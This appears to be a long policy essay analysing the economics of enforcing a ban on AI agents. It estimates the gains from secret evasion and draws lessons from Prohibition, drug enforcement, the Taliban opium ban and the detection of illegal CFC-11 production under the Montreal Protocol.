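In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly gave them one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast.

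Random assignment makes it unlikely that better researchers chose the better model. But the trial was small, tested a method on one task with an easily measured result, and compared a newer model with an older one. An experiment to measure the gain from evading a ban on agents would give both groups the same model and allow only one group to run it as an agent. It would also have to last long enough for people to reorganise their work around the agent, since much of an agent's advantage comes from working unsupervised.

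### A cheap rewrite and flat profits

Software companies have reported some of the largest savings. GitHub recently used AI agents to rewrite the software behind its Copilot agent in another programming language. Toub, the Microsoft engineer who led the work, wrote in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that GitHub could not have afforded the project before agents. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the new program has more than 800,000 lines and took about three and a half months. Toub said the work took around $120,000 in AI use and three weeks of his own time, and estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

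If that team had six engineers who each cost $250,000 a year, the rewrite would have cost between $1.5 million and $3 million. The AI bill was 4 to 8 per cent of that. Anthropic, which sells coding agents, reports similar savings. It says rewriting a million lines of code used to cost $3 million to $4 million over four years and now often costs tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

These comparisons overstate what people would lose under a ban on agents. GitHub had not paid for the rewrite before agents made it cheap, so it was probably worth less to the company than a team would have cost. The headlines examined in Jovanović's *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026) credited one engineer and $120,000, which also leaves out other people's work. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) mentions human review and 128 separate sets of changes.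 Engineers could have done some of the rewrite with AI services that would stay legal, by asking for a translation of one component, testing it and then requesting the next.

Rewriting existing software also suits agents unusually well, because they can check the new program against the old one. Engineer's Codex notes that new products are harder, because nobody can specify in advance how they should work or feel. Even in a rewrite, agents tend to miss the old program's undocumented behaviour.

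The gains look much smaller in company profits. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people for the consultancy McKinsey. Only 37 per cent said AI had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. About 6 per cent credited AI with at least 5 per cent of operating profit and called its effect significant. Yet 80 per cent of those who used AI at work said it had made them more productive.

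Agent use grew over the same year, mainly in large organisations. Among those with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, the share using agents beyond the pilot stage in at least one part of the business rose from 27 to 40 per cent. Among smaller organisations it stayed at 22 per cent. Nearly a third of all respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy some software because coding agents could build it in-house. About a fifth said the running costs of AI had limited its use.

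Employers have also cut fewer jobs than they expected. In McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, 32 per cent of respondents in 2025 thought AI would reduce their organisation's workforce within a year, but only 14 per cent reported a reduction in 2026. If a firm keeps the same staff and sells the same amount, the hours AI saves do not increase its profit.

The survey and the rewrite are consistent with each other. A software project may cost a tenth of what it used to, but if such projects make up 2 per cent of a company's spending, total costs fall by less than 2 per cent. Managers may also not know how much of their profit to attribute to AI. The 37 per cent is only the share who saw any effect, so it could stay the same while the effect grew in the companies that had one.

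Reported profits could also understate the gain from breaking a ban. When every firm can use agents legally, competition forces them to pass much of what they save on to customers. Under a ban, most competitors would obey and have higher costs, so a firm that secretly used agents could match their prices and keep the savings.

### Estimates for the whole economy

Economists often estimate the effect of AI on an economy by multiplying the share of output that comes from the affected tasks by the average cost saving on those tasks. Daron Acemoglu used this approach in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) to estimate that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years. But at this scale, small changes in the assumptions make a large difference. If agents could do tasks that make up 10 per cent of world output for 10 per cent less than services could, the gain would be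 1 per cent of output, or $1 trillion a year in a world economy of $100 trillion.

This approach works best for modest changes and leaves out AI's effect on invention. Growth models in which AI does research can predict far larger gains, because each improvement in technology speeds up the next. Their results depend heavily on how easily AI can replace people in the remaining tasks. If a few essential tasks still need people, they slow the whole economy, as human approval did in the earlier example.

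Models of AI's economic effects usually estimate what society would gain if everyone could use AI openly. People using banned agents in secret could obtain only part of that gain, because they could not advertise their agents or connect them to every supplier and customer. To estimate the losses from a ban, a model would also have to treat services and agents separately.

### An illustrative firm

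None of these methods yields a reliable figure for the gap between agents and services, but a simple example shows which numbers matter most. Consider a firm with 100 employees and a wage bill of $15 million a year. AI services would save it 20 per cent of that, or $3 million, and agents would save it 35 per cent, or $5.25 million. Using agents illegally costs an extra $0.5 million, for example for private computers, false records and higher pay for staff who keep the secret. The gain from evasion is

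*g* = *W*(*a* − *s*) − *k*

where *W* is the wage bill, *a* and *s* are the shares that agents and services save, and *k* is the extra cost. For this firm, 15 per cent of $15 million is $2.25 million, and subtracting $0.5 million leaves $1.75 million a year. This is the amount the owners would weigh against the penalty and the chance of being caught. Someone who forgot about services would put the gain at $4.75 million, nearly three times too high.

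| Change to the example | Gain from evasion per year |
|---|---|
| No change | $1.75 million |
| Services save 10% | $3.25 million |
| Services save 30% | $0.25 million |
| Agents save 25% | $0.25 million |
| Agents save 50% | $4 million |
| Extra costs are $2 million | $0.25 million |
| Wage bill is $3 million | a loss of $0.05 million |
| Wage bill is $150 million | $22 million |

Each percentage point of difference between the savings rates of agents and services is worth $150,000 a year to this firm, so small errors in the two rates can produce a large error in the gain. If services save 15 to 25 per cent and agents save 30 to 40 per cent, the difference could be from 5 to 25 points, and the gain from $0.25 million to $3.25 million.

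Governments could reduce the gain from using banned agents by helping services improve, as well as by making agents harder to hide. Raising the saving from services to 30 per cent has the same effect on this firm as adding $1.5 million to its extra costs, and it also benefits firms that obey the law. But a better model may improve agents just as much, and if both savings rates rose by ten percentage points, the gain would not change.

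Firm size matters because some of the costs of hiding AI agents are the same for small and large firms. If the extra costs stayed at $0.5 million, a firm would need a wage bill above $3.3 million to gain anything by breaking the ban. A firm with a wage bill of $150 million would gain $22 million a year, although it would probably find it harder to keep the secret among so many employees.

The example covers only savings on wages. Agents might also bring in new customers or let a firm offer something its competitors cannot, and either could be worth more than the wages saved. But an illegal agent might also make an expensive mistake, and the firm probably couldn't sue the supplier.

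### Laboratories and states

A leading AI laboratory would have far more to gain, because agents could speed up its research as well as cut its costs. A heavily redacted METR study suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, Newsroom America reported in November 2026. That estimate covers all the help researchers get from AI, including help that services could provide. People also still play an important part, and METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models, could fully automate AI research and development.

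Suppose a laboratory spends $10 billion a year on research, and agents would double the pace of that research while services would make it 1.5 times as fast. Agents would then give the laboratory a third more research than services would for the same money. If we value that extra research at what it would cost to buy, the gain is about $3.3 billion a year, nearly 2,000 times the illustrative firm's gain. Even if services made research 1.9 times as fast, the gain would be over $500 million a year, or about 300 times the firm's.

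The laboratory might care more about its lead over competitors. In one year it would do as much research as it could have done in two years without AI, while a law-abiding rival of the same size would do eighteen months' worth. The first company with a better model can win many of the customers, so that six-month lead could be worth more than the research cost.

A state could gain far more than a firm. In a country with an output of $5 trillion a year, agents that raised output by 1 per cent more than services did would be worth an extra $50 billion a year, almost 30,000 times the firm's gain. But a government could not hide agents used throughout its economy, so to get the full benefit it would have to leave the treaty or openly ignore it.

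Secret military use would be narrower but could matter more to a government. Branwen observed that the United States Air Force struggled to find enough people to supervise its drones, and that operational pressure was reducing human control over them. In a war, a force that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not. A government that fears such a defeat may not measure the value of agents in money at all, and how much it values them will depend on whether it believes its rivals already have them.

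## What did alcohol and drug prohibition achieve?

Economists have studied the bans on alcohol and narcotics more closely than any other bans on profitable goods. American Prohibition cut drinking sharply at first, and drug laws keep the prices of cocaine and heroin well above what they would be if the drugs were legal. But bootleggers and drug dealers kept supplying millions of customers, and extra police pressure on them often achieved less than the price model predicts.

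### Drinking under Prohibition

Most alcohol sales between 1920 and 1933 were illegal, so nobody kept full records of them. Miron and Zwiebel's *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991) therefore estimates consumption from statistics on mortality, mental health and crime, such as deaths from cirrhosis of the liver and arrests for drunkenness. These figures tend to rise and fall with consumption, so their level during Prohibition gives a rough idea of how much people drank.

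By this estimate, alcohol consumption fell to about 30 per cent of its earlier level when Prohibition began, then rose over the next several years to 60 or 70 per cent. Americans drank about as much just after repeal as in the last years of the ban, and only later returned to their pre-Prohibition level.

Drinking did not jump when Prohibition ended in 1933, perhaps because the law by then restrained hardly anyone, or because it had lastingly changed people's habits. The Depression makes the cause harder to identify, since people with less money buy less alcohol.

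Cirrhosis deaths and drunkenness arrests are imperfect measures of alcohol consumption. A damaged liver partly recovers when a drinker stops, so cirrhosis deaths fall soon after consumption does. But heavier drinking takes years to kill, so the deaths may not reflect a rebound in consumption. Arrests respond faster, but they also depend on how willing police are to make them.

It is also unclear how much of the fall Prohibition caused. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) compared death rates across states and found that state bans had a minimal effect. Part of the national decline in cirrhosis came before 1920, perhaps because of earlier federal measures against alcohol. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) concluded that Prohibition had a modest effect on consumption and may even have increased it. Drinkers may not have cared much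 about price, or the ban may have made alcohol more attractive. The explanation with some support in the data is that prices rose less than people assume, because bootleggers paid no taxes and ignored regulations.

If the higher estimates are right, Prohibition still cut drinking by a third in its later years. That would satisfy a government that only wanted to reduce use, but Prohibition failed to prevent a mass market. It probably also caused deaths. *Violence and the U.S. Prohibition of Drugs and Alcohol* (Miron, 1999) found that homicide rates rose when the government enforced its bans on alcohol and drugs more strictly, even after allowing for the economy, the age of the population and the availability of guns.

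### More prisoners, cheaper cocaine

American drug enforcement has been far harsher than Prohibition was. Caulkins and Reuter estimated that drug control in the late 2000s cost about $40 billion a year, three quarters of it for enforcement, and that roughly half a million people were behind bars for drug offences. They also estimated that a cocaine seller's risk of prison was more than five times as high in 2005 as in 1985. Yet the price of cocaine, adjusted for purity and inflation, fell by three quarters over the same period.

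If dealers charge for risk, the price should have gone up. Caulkins and Reuter offered several reasons why it fell, though they could not say how much each contributed:

- Dealing may have become less dangerous as sellers grew older and violence declined, so dealers could charge less for physical risk.
- Prisons released a steady stream of convicted dealers who struggled to find legal jobs. Many could go back to selling, which made it easy to replace the people the police had just arrested.
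- As the market grew, buyers got to know more sellers and could play them off against each other. Larger operations may also have been cheaper to run.

This evidence does not show that enforcement is useless. Caulkins and Reuter believed that a ban with modest policing keeps prices much higher than a legal market would, but that more policing adds little. Pollack and Reuter concluded from the same pattern that some rich countries should spend less on enforcement, especially on forms that do a lot of social harm, such as mass imprisonment.

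Eradicating crops raises the street price even less. Caulkins and Reuter noted that drugs in the producing country cost only 1 to 2 per cent of what users in rich countries pay, because most of the risk, and therefore most of the cost, comes from smuggling and selling. If eradication made the price in Peru five times as high and each trader passed on only the extra dollars, the retail price would rise by 4 to 8 per cent. Computing power probably makes up a much larger share of the cost of an AI agent, so a shortage of chips should raise the price of illegal agents more than a shortage of coca raises the price of cocaine.

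### How much does the ban itself add?

The gap between the farm price and the street price looks like a measure of what prohibition does, but legal goods show large gaps too. Miron, in *The Effect of Drug Prohibition on Drug Prices* (2003), compared American retail prices with the price of the raw material in each product:

| Product | Retail price as a multiple of the raw material's price |
|---|---|
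| Heroin | 844 |
| Beer in a bar | 556 |
| Hot chocolate in a coffee bar | 441 |
| Cocaine | 262 |
| Espresso drink | 126 to 148 |
| Ground coffee in a shop | 3 to 3.5 |

Estimates of how much the ban raised cocaine's price depend on which legal product cocaine would resemble. If shops sold it like ground coffee, the ban has made it about 80 times as expensive. If cafés sold it like espresso, the ban has only doubled its price, and made heroin about six times as expensive. Miron thought espresso was the more plausible comparison because users buy drugs in small, processed amounts, but he acknowledged that coffee bars and crack houses differ in many ways. He also compared illegal prices with what laboratories and hospitals pay for legal supplies. After adjusting for the legal sellers' monopoly profits, he estimated that illegal cocaine cost four times its free-market price and heroin perhaps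 nineteen times.

Miron's estimates are lower than earlier ones partly because he counted the money drug dealers save by operating illegally. Taxes, safety rules, labour law and advertising account for about half the price of a typical legal product, and dealers avoid most of those costs. His figures still imply that prohibition has a sizeable effect on consumption. With a price elasticity of −0.5, doubling the price would cut consumption by 29 per cent, and quadrupling the price would cut consumption by half.

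### Preventing a mass market

Besides the greater risk to each seller in a small market, Caulkins and Reuter gave other reasons to think that enforcement prevents mass markets better than it shrinks them. At first only a few people know how to smuggle a new drug or make it in quantity, and newcomers learn from them. Arresting one of those few can cut off many customers, whereas in an established market the remaining dealers just order more. An early arrest can also prevent a chain of new users, since people usually try a drug because a friend introduces them to it.

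Several cases fit this view. Methamphetamine was popular on the American West Coast for years before it became common in Missouri, and legal products seldom spread so slowly. LSD became scarce around 2001, after the authorities imprisoned a few key producers. By contrast, Caulkins and Reuter found hardly any country that had reduced a mass drug market to a small one. Their clearest example was China's suppression of opium in the 1950s, under a government that used far more coercion than a democracy would tolerate.

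The evidence for prevention is weaker than the reasoning behind it. Pollack and Reuter pointed out that few of the many attractive new drugs ever find a large market, but that this may reflect fashion as much as policing. When presenting its World Drug Report, the United Nations (2026) said that 755 new psychoactive substances were on sale in 2024, all outside international drug control. None has become as popular as the drugs that the treaties cover, so many drug markets evidently stay small without a worldwide ban. Caulkins and Reuter listed ketamine among the drugs that police may have held back, but it has since become much more common.

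Caulkins and Reuter were writing about markets that were already illegal, so AI agents may not belong in the harder category even though they already have a mass market. When a government first bans a legal good, the law-abiding customers leave. This may explain why American cocaine and heroin use shrank in the early twentieth century, and it fits the steep fall in drinking at the start of Prohibition. A ban on agents could therefore empty the open market quickly. Enforcers would then have to stop an illegal market from growing in its place, as bootlegging did in the 1920s. A ban on agents much more capable than any now on sale would be preventive from the start.

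### Why bans favour strong products

Smugglers prefer goods that are valuable for their size. Whiskey contains about eight times as much alcohol per litre as beer. If hiding and moving a litre of either drink costs $2, this adds $4 to the price of 100 millilitres of alcohol sold as beer, but only 50 cents to the same amount sold as whiskey. A ban therefore makes weak products more expensive relative to strong ones, an effect that critics of prohibition call the "iron law".

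During Prohibition, the price of beer rose by more than 700 per cent and that of spirits by only 270 per cent, according to a paper from the Cato Institute, a think tank that opposes drug prohibition. Beer's price relative to spirits thus more than doubled, and Americans drank more spirits than before the ban. The price data come from Irving Fisher, an economist who supported Prohibition and quoted them to show that it was working.

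Fentanyl looks like a more extreme case of the same effect. It is roughly fifty times as strong as heroin, so a smuggler can carry the same number of doses in about a fiftieth of the space. Chemists can also make it indoors, without poppy fields that the authorities could find. The North American opioid crisis has killed nearly a million people since 2000, though deaths from synthetic opioids fell in both the United States and Canada in 2024.

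However, the iron law does not explain why fentanyl arrived when it did. Heroin had been illegal for most of a century before fentanyl displaced much of it in North America, and Europeans kept using heroin under similar laws. The United Nations traced the American crisis to drug companies' aggressive marketing and doctors' overprescription of legal painkillers, which left many people dependent on opioids. Buyers also have to want the stronger product. Cannabis is bulky and smells, yet it had 256 million users in 2024, four times as many as all opioids combined, according to DB Recovery Resources' *UNODC World Drug Report 2026* (2026).

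Europe may soon provide a better test. Its heroin comes mainly from Afghanistan, where production has collapsed. Meanwhile, European police are seizing more nitazenes, synthetic opioids, some of them stronger than fentanyl. If heroin runs short and dealers replace it with nitazenes, a successful ban on one drug will have led people to use a more dangerous one.

If a ban on AI agents relied on tracking computer chips, illegal developers would similarly look for models that do the most work on the least hardware, because each extra chip would raise the risk of discovery.

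### Production moves elsewhere

Enforcement in one country often pushes production into another. Coca growing declined in Peru from the mid-1990s and in Bolivia a few years later, but for a time Colombian farmers made up the difference. Caulkins and Reuter found that Mexico, South America, Southwest Asia and Southeast Asia were each the main source of heroin in the United States at some point over 25 years. The crop is such a small part of a drug's final price that traffickers can easily afford to pay new farmers more than the old ones.

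Smuggling routes move just as readily. Seizures of cocaine in Western and Central Europe increased sevenfold between 2014 and 2023, according to UNRIC's *Europe, the world’s second-largest market for cocaine* (2026). In 2024 traffickers shifted from the big North Sea ports of Belgium, the Netherlands and Germany to smaller ones in France, Spain and Portugal, where searches may be less likely.

The cocaine trade has kept growing. The latest World Drug Report estimates that manufacturers made nearly five times as much cocaine in 2024 as ten years earlier. Output reached 3,708 tonnes in 2023, a third more than the year before, and ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian information service, put that year's seizures at 2,275 tonnes. Seized cocaine often contains other substances, so one cannot simply subtract seizures from output. But police around the world seize large quantities without stopping the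 growth. About 25 million people used cocaine in 2024, up from 17 million in 2013.

A ban in one country does not explain every increase in drug production elsewhere. Poppy fields in Myanmar covered 53,100 hectares in 2025, the most in ten years (Mishra, 2025, *Myanmar*). Afghanistan's ban may have encouraged some of this planting, but the increase began in 2020, before the ban, and the UN blamed war and economic collapse.

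### The Taliban's opium ban

The strongest evidence against pessimism about drug bans comes from Afghanistan, which used to produce about 80 per cent of the world's illegal opium. The Taliban outlawed poppy growing in April 2022, eight months after they took power. UNODC's *Afghanistan Opium Survey 2025* (2025), from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, shows what happened next, and this year's survey adds a sharp reversal:

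| Year | Land under poppy (hectares) | Farm price of opium per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 232,000 | under $100 before the ban |
| 2023 | 10,800 | $408 in August |
| 2024 | 12,800 | about $730 in the first half |
| 2025 | 10,200 | $570 |
| 2026 | more than 43,000 | $500 |

Within a year of the Taliban's ban, farmers abandoned 95 per cent of the poppy crop. The Taliban had advantages that few drug enforcers have. They controlled almost the whole country and were willing to use force, and poppy fields are easy to spot because they stand in the open for months. Most farmers obeyed without anyone having to destroy their plants.

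Afghan farmers who obeyed the ban lost income. Euronews' *Afghan farmers suffer heavy losses after Taliban ban opium poppy cultivation* (2025) reported that 85 per cent of families in the northern provinces could not replace what they had earned from poppies. More than 40 per cent of farmland lay fallow, partly because of drought and partly because no other crop was profitable, according to the BBC's *Afghan opium crop plummets after Taliban ban* (2025). Yawar, Hassib and Noori (2026), in *Taliban's poppy ban falters*, interviewed a farmer in Balkh province who had bought carpets and mirrors for his house with poppy money. He now grows cotton and wheat, and his children are malnourished.

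Drug users abroad noticed little at first, because traffickers had large stocks to sell. In June the UN expected these stocks to last until the end of 2026 and a serious shortage of Afghan opiates to follow in 2027. UN News' *Afghanistan opium production jumps fivefold as farmers find ways round Taliban ban* (2026) mentions early signs that less heroin is reaching Europe. The ban is more than four years old, but its main effect on consumption may be still to come.

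That effect may now be smaller, because farmers have started planting again. Production rose from about 300 tonnes in 2025 to just under 1,500 in 2026, and the number of provinces with significant cultivation rose from 11 to 16. Three quarters of the crop now grows in the northeast, whereas most grew in the southwest before the ban. Farmers hide small plots inside wheat fields or walled compounds, and stagger their planting so that inspectors cannot find everything in one visit.

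The ban's early success raised the price of opium, which gives farmers much of their reason to break the ban. Before the ban, the opium from an average hectare sold for less than $2,700. In 2026 it sold for about $17,000. The Taliban say they destroyed 22,000 hectares of poppy this year. If the UN's total leaves out those fields, they destroyed about a third of what farmers planted. A farmer with a one-in-three chance of losing the crop could still expect more than $11,000 a hectare, four times the old income, though he would also risk punishment.

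Bjelica (2026) reports in *Afghan Opium Poppy Cultivation on the Rise* hearing from Afghan growers who had gone to Pakistan and Iran to plant poppy. Pakistan's government denies that production is widespread, but Ariana News' *Afghanistan opium ban shifts cultivation to Pakistan and Iran, experts warn* (2026) describes the country's Balochistan province as a key centre of cultivation. According to the UN's estimates up to June, other countries' extra output has not made up for the fall in Afghanistan's.

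The Taliban dispute the UN's new figures, according to Pajhwok Afghan News' *UNODC reports rise in opium poppy cultivation, production in Afghanistan* (2026). Even if the figures are right, farmers still grow poppy on less than a fifth of the land they used in 2022. The UN considers it too early to tell whether the increase is temporary or the start of a revival, according to ABC News' *UN reports a sharp rise in Afghanistan poppy cultivation* (2026). A year earlier, the UN had praised the ban's "scale and durability" in its survey.

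### When competitors feel forced to join in

People consume drugs, but businesses would use AI agents to produce things, and this changes how a ban can fail. Demand for hard drugs comes mostly from dependent users, and the heaviest users account for 84 per cent of American spending on cocaine. A person who gives up cocaine loses nothing when a neighbour keeps taking it. A company would not be addicted to AI agents, but if it gave them up it can lose customers to a rival that keeps using them to lower its costs.

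Suppose several firms each do the same work at a cost of $10 million a year and charge $10.5 million for it. Using illegal agents would cut the cost to $8.5 million, including the expense of hiding them. If only one firm cheats, the price stays the same and law-abiding firms still make $500,000 a year. If so many cheat that the price falls to $9 million, a law-abiding firm loses $1 million a year.

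Cheating improves a firm's result by $1.5 million in both situations. But in the second, a firm that obeys will eventually go bankrupt, so the threat of a ruinous fine is a much weaker deterrent. Owners who would never break the law to get richer might do so to save the company and its employees' jobs. Professional cyclists faced a similar choice when they believed most of their rivals were doping.

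Each new seller in a drug market pushes the price down and makes dealing less attractive to the next one, whereas each new violator of a ban on agents would increase the pressure on everyone else to break it. Enforcers would therefore have to keep violations rare from the beginning and convince honest firms that they were rare, since a false rumour of widespread cheating could create the same pressure.

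Competition also gives enforcers allies that drug police lack. A law-abiding firm that keeps losing contracts to a rival whose prices are implausibly low has a strong reason to ask for an investigation.

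## Why did the ban on ozone-destroying chemicals mostly hold, and how was cheating found?

The ban on ozone-destroying chemicals has worked much better than the bans on alcohol and drugs. Manufacturers once put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam because they are cheap, stable and non-flammable. But CFCs drift up to the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light, and release chlorine that destroys ozone. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut CFC production, and they later banned it completely. The Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty, says countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. This figure leaves out chemicals that factories turn into other products, a use the treaty exempts.

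### Why most countries obeyed

Buyers wanted cold food and warm buildings, and did not care which chemical provided them. Chemical companies first replaced CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone, and later with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone but warm the climate. Large CFC producers such as DuPont could expect to sell the substitutes, so they had less reason to fight a ban that also bound their competitors. The gain from evading the ban was small because the legal products worked nearly as well. The same would be true of a ban on AI agents only if AI services could replace agents as well as Drexler expects.

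The deadlines also kept costs down. Rich countries had to stop making CFCs by 1996, but developing countries had until 2010. Developing countries may still produce limited amounts of HCFCs until 2040. Owners could keep using the refrigerators and other equipment they already had.

The treaty's trade rules gave countries a reason to join. Members could not trade CFCs with non-members, and they restricted imports of products that contained CFCs. A country that refused to join therefore risked losing its supply of the chemicals and foreign customers for its refrigerators. Each new member shrank the market left to non-members, and every country in the United Nations eventually joined. Members of a ban on AI agents could likewise refuse to trade chips and AI services with non-members, but this would put little pressure on a large country that makes its own.

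Rich countries also paid poorer ones to comply through the treaty's Multilateral Fund, which covers the extra cost of switching, such as new factory equipment and training for technicians. By December 2025 the Fund had approved $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects in 144 countries, according to *Replenished Funding, Renewed Ambition* (2026), a briefing from the Environmental Investigation Agency, which campaigns against environmental crime. That is an average of about $420,000 per project. Some of the money pays for the government offices that run the phase-out in each country, so the Fund also supports enforcement.

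Paying countries to give up agents could cost far more. In the earlier example, agents were worth an extra $50 billion a year to a country with an output of $5 trillion. The Fund has approved less than $5 billion for 144 countries in more than three decades.

Even the ozone treaty's members are reluctant to pay. Its expert panel estimated that the Fund would need between $1.28 billion and $1.76 billion for 2027 to 2029. In November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million, and nearly half of that was money left over from earlier years.

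### Smugglers in the 1990s

The United States began taxing CFCs in 1990, and by 1995 the tax on the most common kinds was $5.35 a pound. Production for ordinary uses ended in 1996. Tens of millions of American cars still had air conditioners that ran on CFC-12, and factories abroad could still make it legally. Smugglers bought CFCs for about $2 a pound and resold them for up to ten times as much. While imports were still legal, an importer who bought at the same price and paid the tax had to charge at least $7.35 to break even, so a smuggler could charge less and still make a large profit.

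Trade in recycled CFCs remained legal, and recycled gas is hard to tell from new gas, so some smugglers labelled new CFCs as recycled. Others told customs officers that a shipment was passing through to another country, then sold it in the United States.

In 1994, American customs, tax and environmental officials began a joint investigation in Miami called Operation Cool Breeze. They seized hundreds of tonnes of CFCs, and prosecutors won a series of convictions. In 1997 the Environmental Investigation Agency estimated that 6,000 to 10,000 tons of CFCs a year were entering Europe despite the ban, mainly from Russia, India and China. The Los Angeles Times' *Many Nations Circumventing Ban on CFCs, Environmental Group Says* describes how the agency's investigators set up a dummy company and received offers of large quantities within days.

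Arrests made smuggling riskier, but the trade also faded because demand fell. Air conditioners in new cars used an HFC instead of CFCs, and drivers scrapped their old cars or had the air conditioners converted. Supply also shrank. Russia closed its CFC factories in 2000 with foreign funding, and developing countries had to phase out CFCs by 2010. In 1997, treaty members also agreed to license imports and exports, which made false paperwork easier to spot.

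Illegal demand for AI agents would be less likely to fade in this way. A firm that had reorganised its work around agents before the ban would be like the owner of an old car, and might adapt in time. But if developers kept improving agents secretly or in countries outside the treaty, each improvement could attract new customers.

### The decline that slowed down

By 2010 all countries were supposed to have stopped making CFC-11, which manufacturers used mainly to create the bubbles in insulating foam. Old foam and refrigerators still leaked the gas, but these emissions should have fallen steadily. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and an international group of scientists called AGAGE each run a network of remote stations, far from factories, that measure the gas.

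In 2018 Stephen Montzka, a NOAA scientist, and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the concentration of CFC-11 was falling too slowly. It had fallen by 0.8 per cent a year from 2002 to 2012. *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021) put the decline from 2014 to 2018 at only about 0.5 per cent a year.

A slower decline in CFC-11 can reveal new emissions because scientists know roughly how fast the gas breaks down. Ultraviolet light in the upper atmosphere destroys about 2 per cent of it each year. If the total falls by less than that, new emissions must be replacing some of what was destroyed. The air held a little over 5 million tonnes of CFC-11, so a slowdown of 0.3 percentage points meant roughly 16,000 tonnes of extra emissions a year. Montzka's more careful calculation gave 13,000 tonnes, plus or minus 5,000.

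The scientists first had to consider whether a change in the winds had slowed the decline of CFC-11, since winds carry the gas high into the atmosphere, where it breaks down. Montzka was already discussing this possibility at conferences in 2016. However, the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown at the same time. Air takes about a year to mix between the hemispheres, so a new source in the north raises the concentration there first. The growing difference made new northern emissions the more likely explanation, but it could not show which country they came from.

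### Following the wind back to eastern China

Two other stations, at Gosan on the South Korean island of Jeju and on the Japanese island of Hateruma, happened to be downwind of the source. When the wind blew from eastern China, their instruments recorded sharp rises in CFC-11.

Matthew Rigby, an atmospheric chemist, and his colleagues used these rises in a 2019 study to work out how much gas the region was emitting. Their method, inverse modelling, has three steps:

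1. A computer model uses weather records to reconstruct where the air in each sample had been over the previous days.
2. From those paths, the model calculates how much an emission from each place would raise the reading at the station.
3. The researchers search for the pattern of emissions that best matches all the readings together.

Eastern China emitted an estimated 6,400 tonnes a year from 2008 to 2012 and 13,400 tonnes a year from 2014 to 2017. Chipperfield and colleagues attribute about 60 per cent of the global rise to this increase, give or take 40 percentage points. Few other regions have stations close enough to measure their emissions, so the rest of the rise could have come from places that nobody was monitoring.

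Old foam was another possible source, but studies of the remaining stocks found this unlikely. Buildings and appliances around the world still contained an estimated 0.9 to 2.3 million tonnes of CFC-11, and demolition releases some of it. These stocks were shrinking, though, and emissions from them would have had to double in one region within a few years for old foam to be the source.

Emissions of carbon tetrachloride also suggested new CFC-11 production. Factories make CFC-11 from this gas, and some of it leaks in the process. Emissions from eastern China rose from about 6,000 tonnes a year in 2011 and 2012 to 10,000 between 2014 and 2017, then fell back. New CFC-11 factories could explain that pattern, while old foam would not. The evidence is weaker at the global level, where emissions of the two gases did not rise and fall together. Factories also use carbon tetrachloride for legal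 purposes, so a rise in its emissions does not prove that they were making CFC-11.

### Cheating to save $150 a tonne

The stations could identify a region, but not the firms responsible. Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA) therefore approached companies that mix the ingredients for foam. They spoke to 21 such companies, according to PlasticsToday's *Surge in atmospheric CFC-11 levels points to illegal Chinese use* (2018). EIA's *Blowing It* (July 2018) presented evidence that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces used CFC-11. EIA calculated that this use could explain most of the extra emissions if it was as common as the firms claimed.

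Some firms admitted knowing that CFC-11 was illegal, and said it made better foam and was about $150 a tonne cheaper than the legal alternative, HCFC-141b. The trade outlet Cooling Post attributed that price difference to a representative of one company, so it may not apply to the whole industry. One factory kept a stock of HCFC-141b "just for show" when inspectors came, and another company put up a sign calling its plant a farm. Producers of CFC-11 moved from place to place to avoid inspections.

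Even if foam makers used five times the 13,000 extra tonnes that reached the air each year, their combined savings were less than $10 million a year. They cheated anyway, so a small gain from evasion does not protect a ban if the risk of punishment is also small. A firm that used 100 tonnes a year would save $15,000. If getting caught cost it $150,000, then by the threshold formula a 9 per cent chance of detection would have been enough to deter it. Either inspectors caught far fewer violators than that or the penalties were too light.

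The timing may also reflect a shortage of HCFC-141b, the legal alternative, which China was phasing out because it damages ozone too. The agency suggested that up to 3,500 small and medium-sized firms could have switched to CFC-11 after supplies fell, according to Global Insulation's *Investigation links chlorofluorocarbon rise to Chinese foam producers* (2018). An agent ban could have the same problem if governments also restricted AI services and made the legal substitute more expensive or less useful.

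Large, well-known companies seem to have behaved differently. One foam supplier thought only firms like Haier, the appliance maker, still used HCFC-141b, though even they did not check all their manufacturing. This was one supplier's opinion, but it fits the idea that companies with a reputation to protect are easier to deter.

### Six years from the first violations to the decline

After these findings, the Chinese authorities investigated and found illegal production, and the country's plastics industry association urged its members to boycott CFC-11, EIA reported. Global CFC-11 emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes, or about a quarter, in 2019. In eastern China, they fell to 10,000 tonnes below their 2014 to 2017 average, returning to their level before the cheating began.

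Public exposure may not fully explain why the illegal production ended. In eastern China, emissions of CFC-12, which factories often make together with CFC-11, dropped in about 2016, and emissions of carbon tetrachloride fell in about 2017. Some illegal production may therefore have ended before Montzka's study appeared, while recently made foam continued to leak CFC-11.

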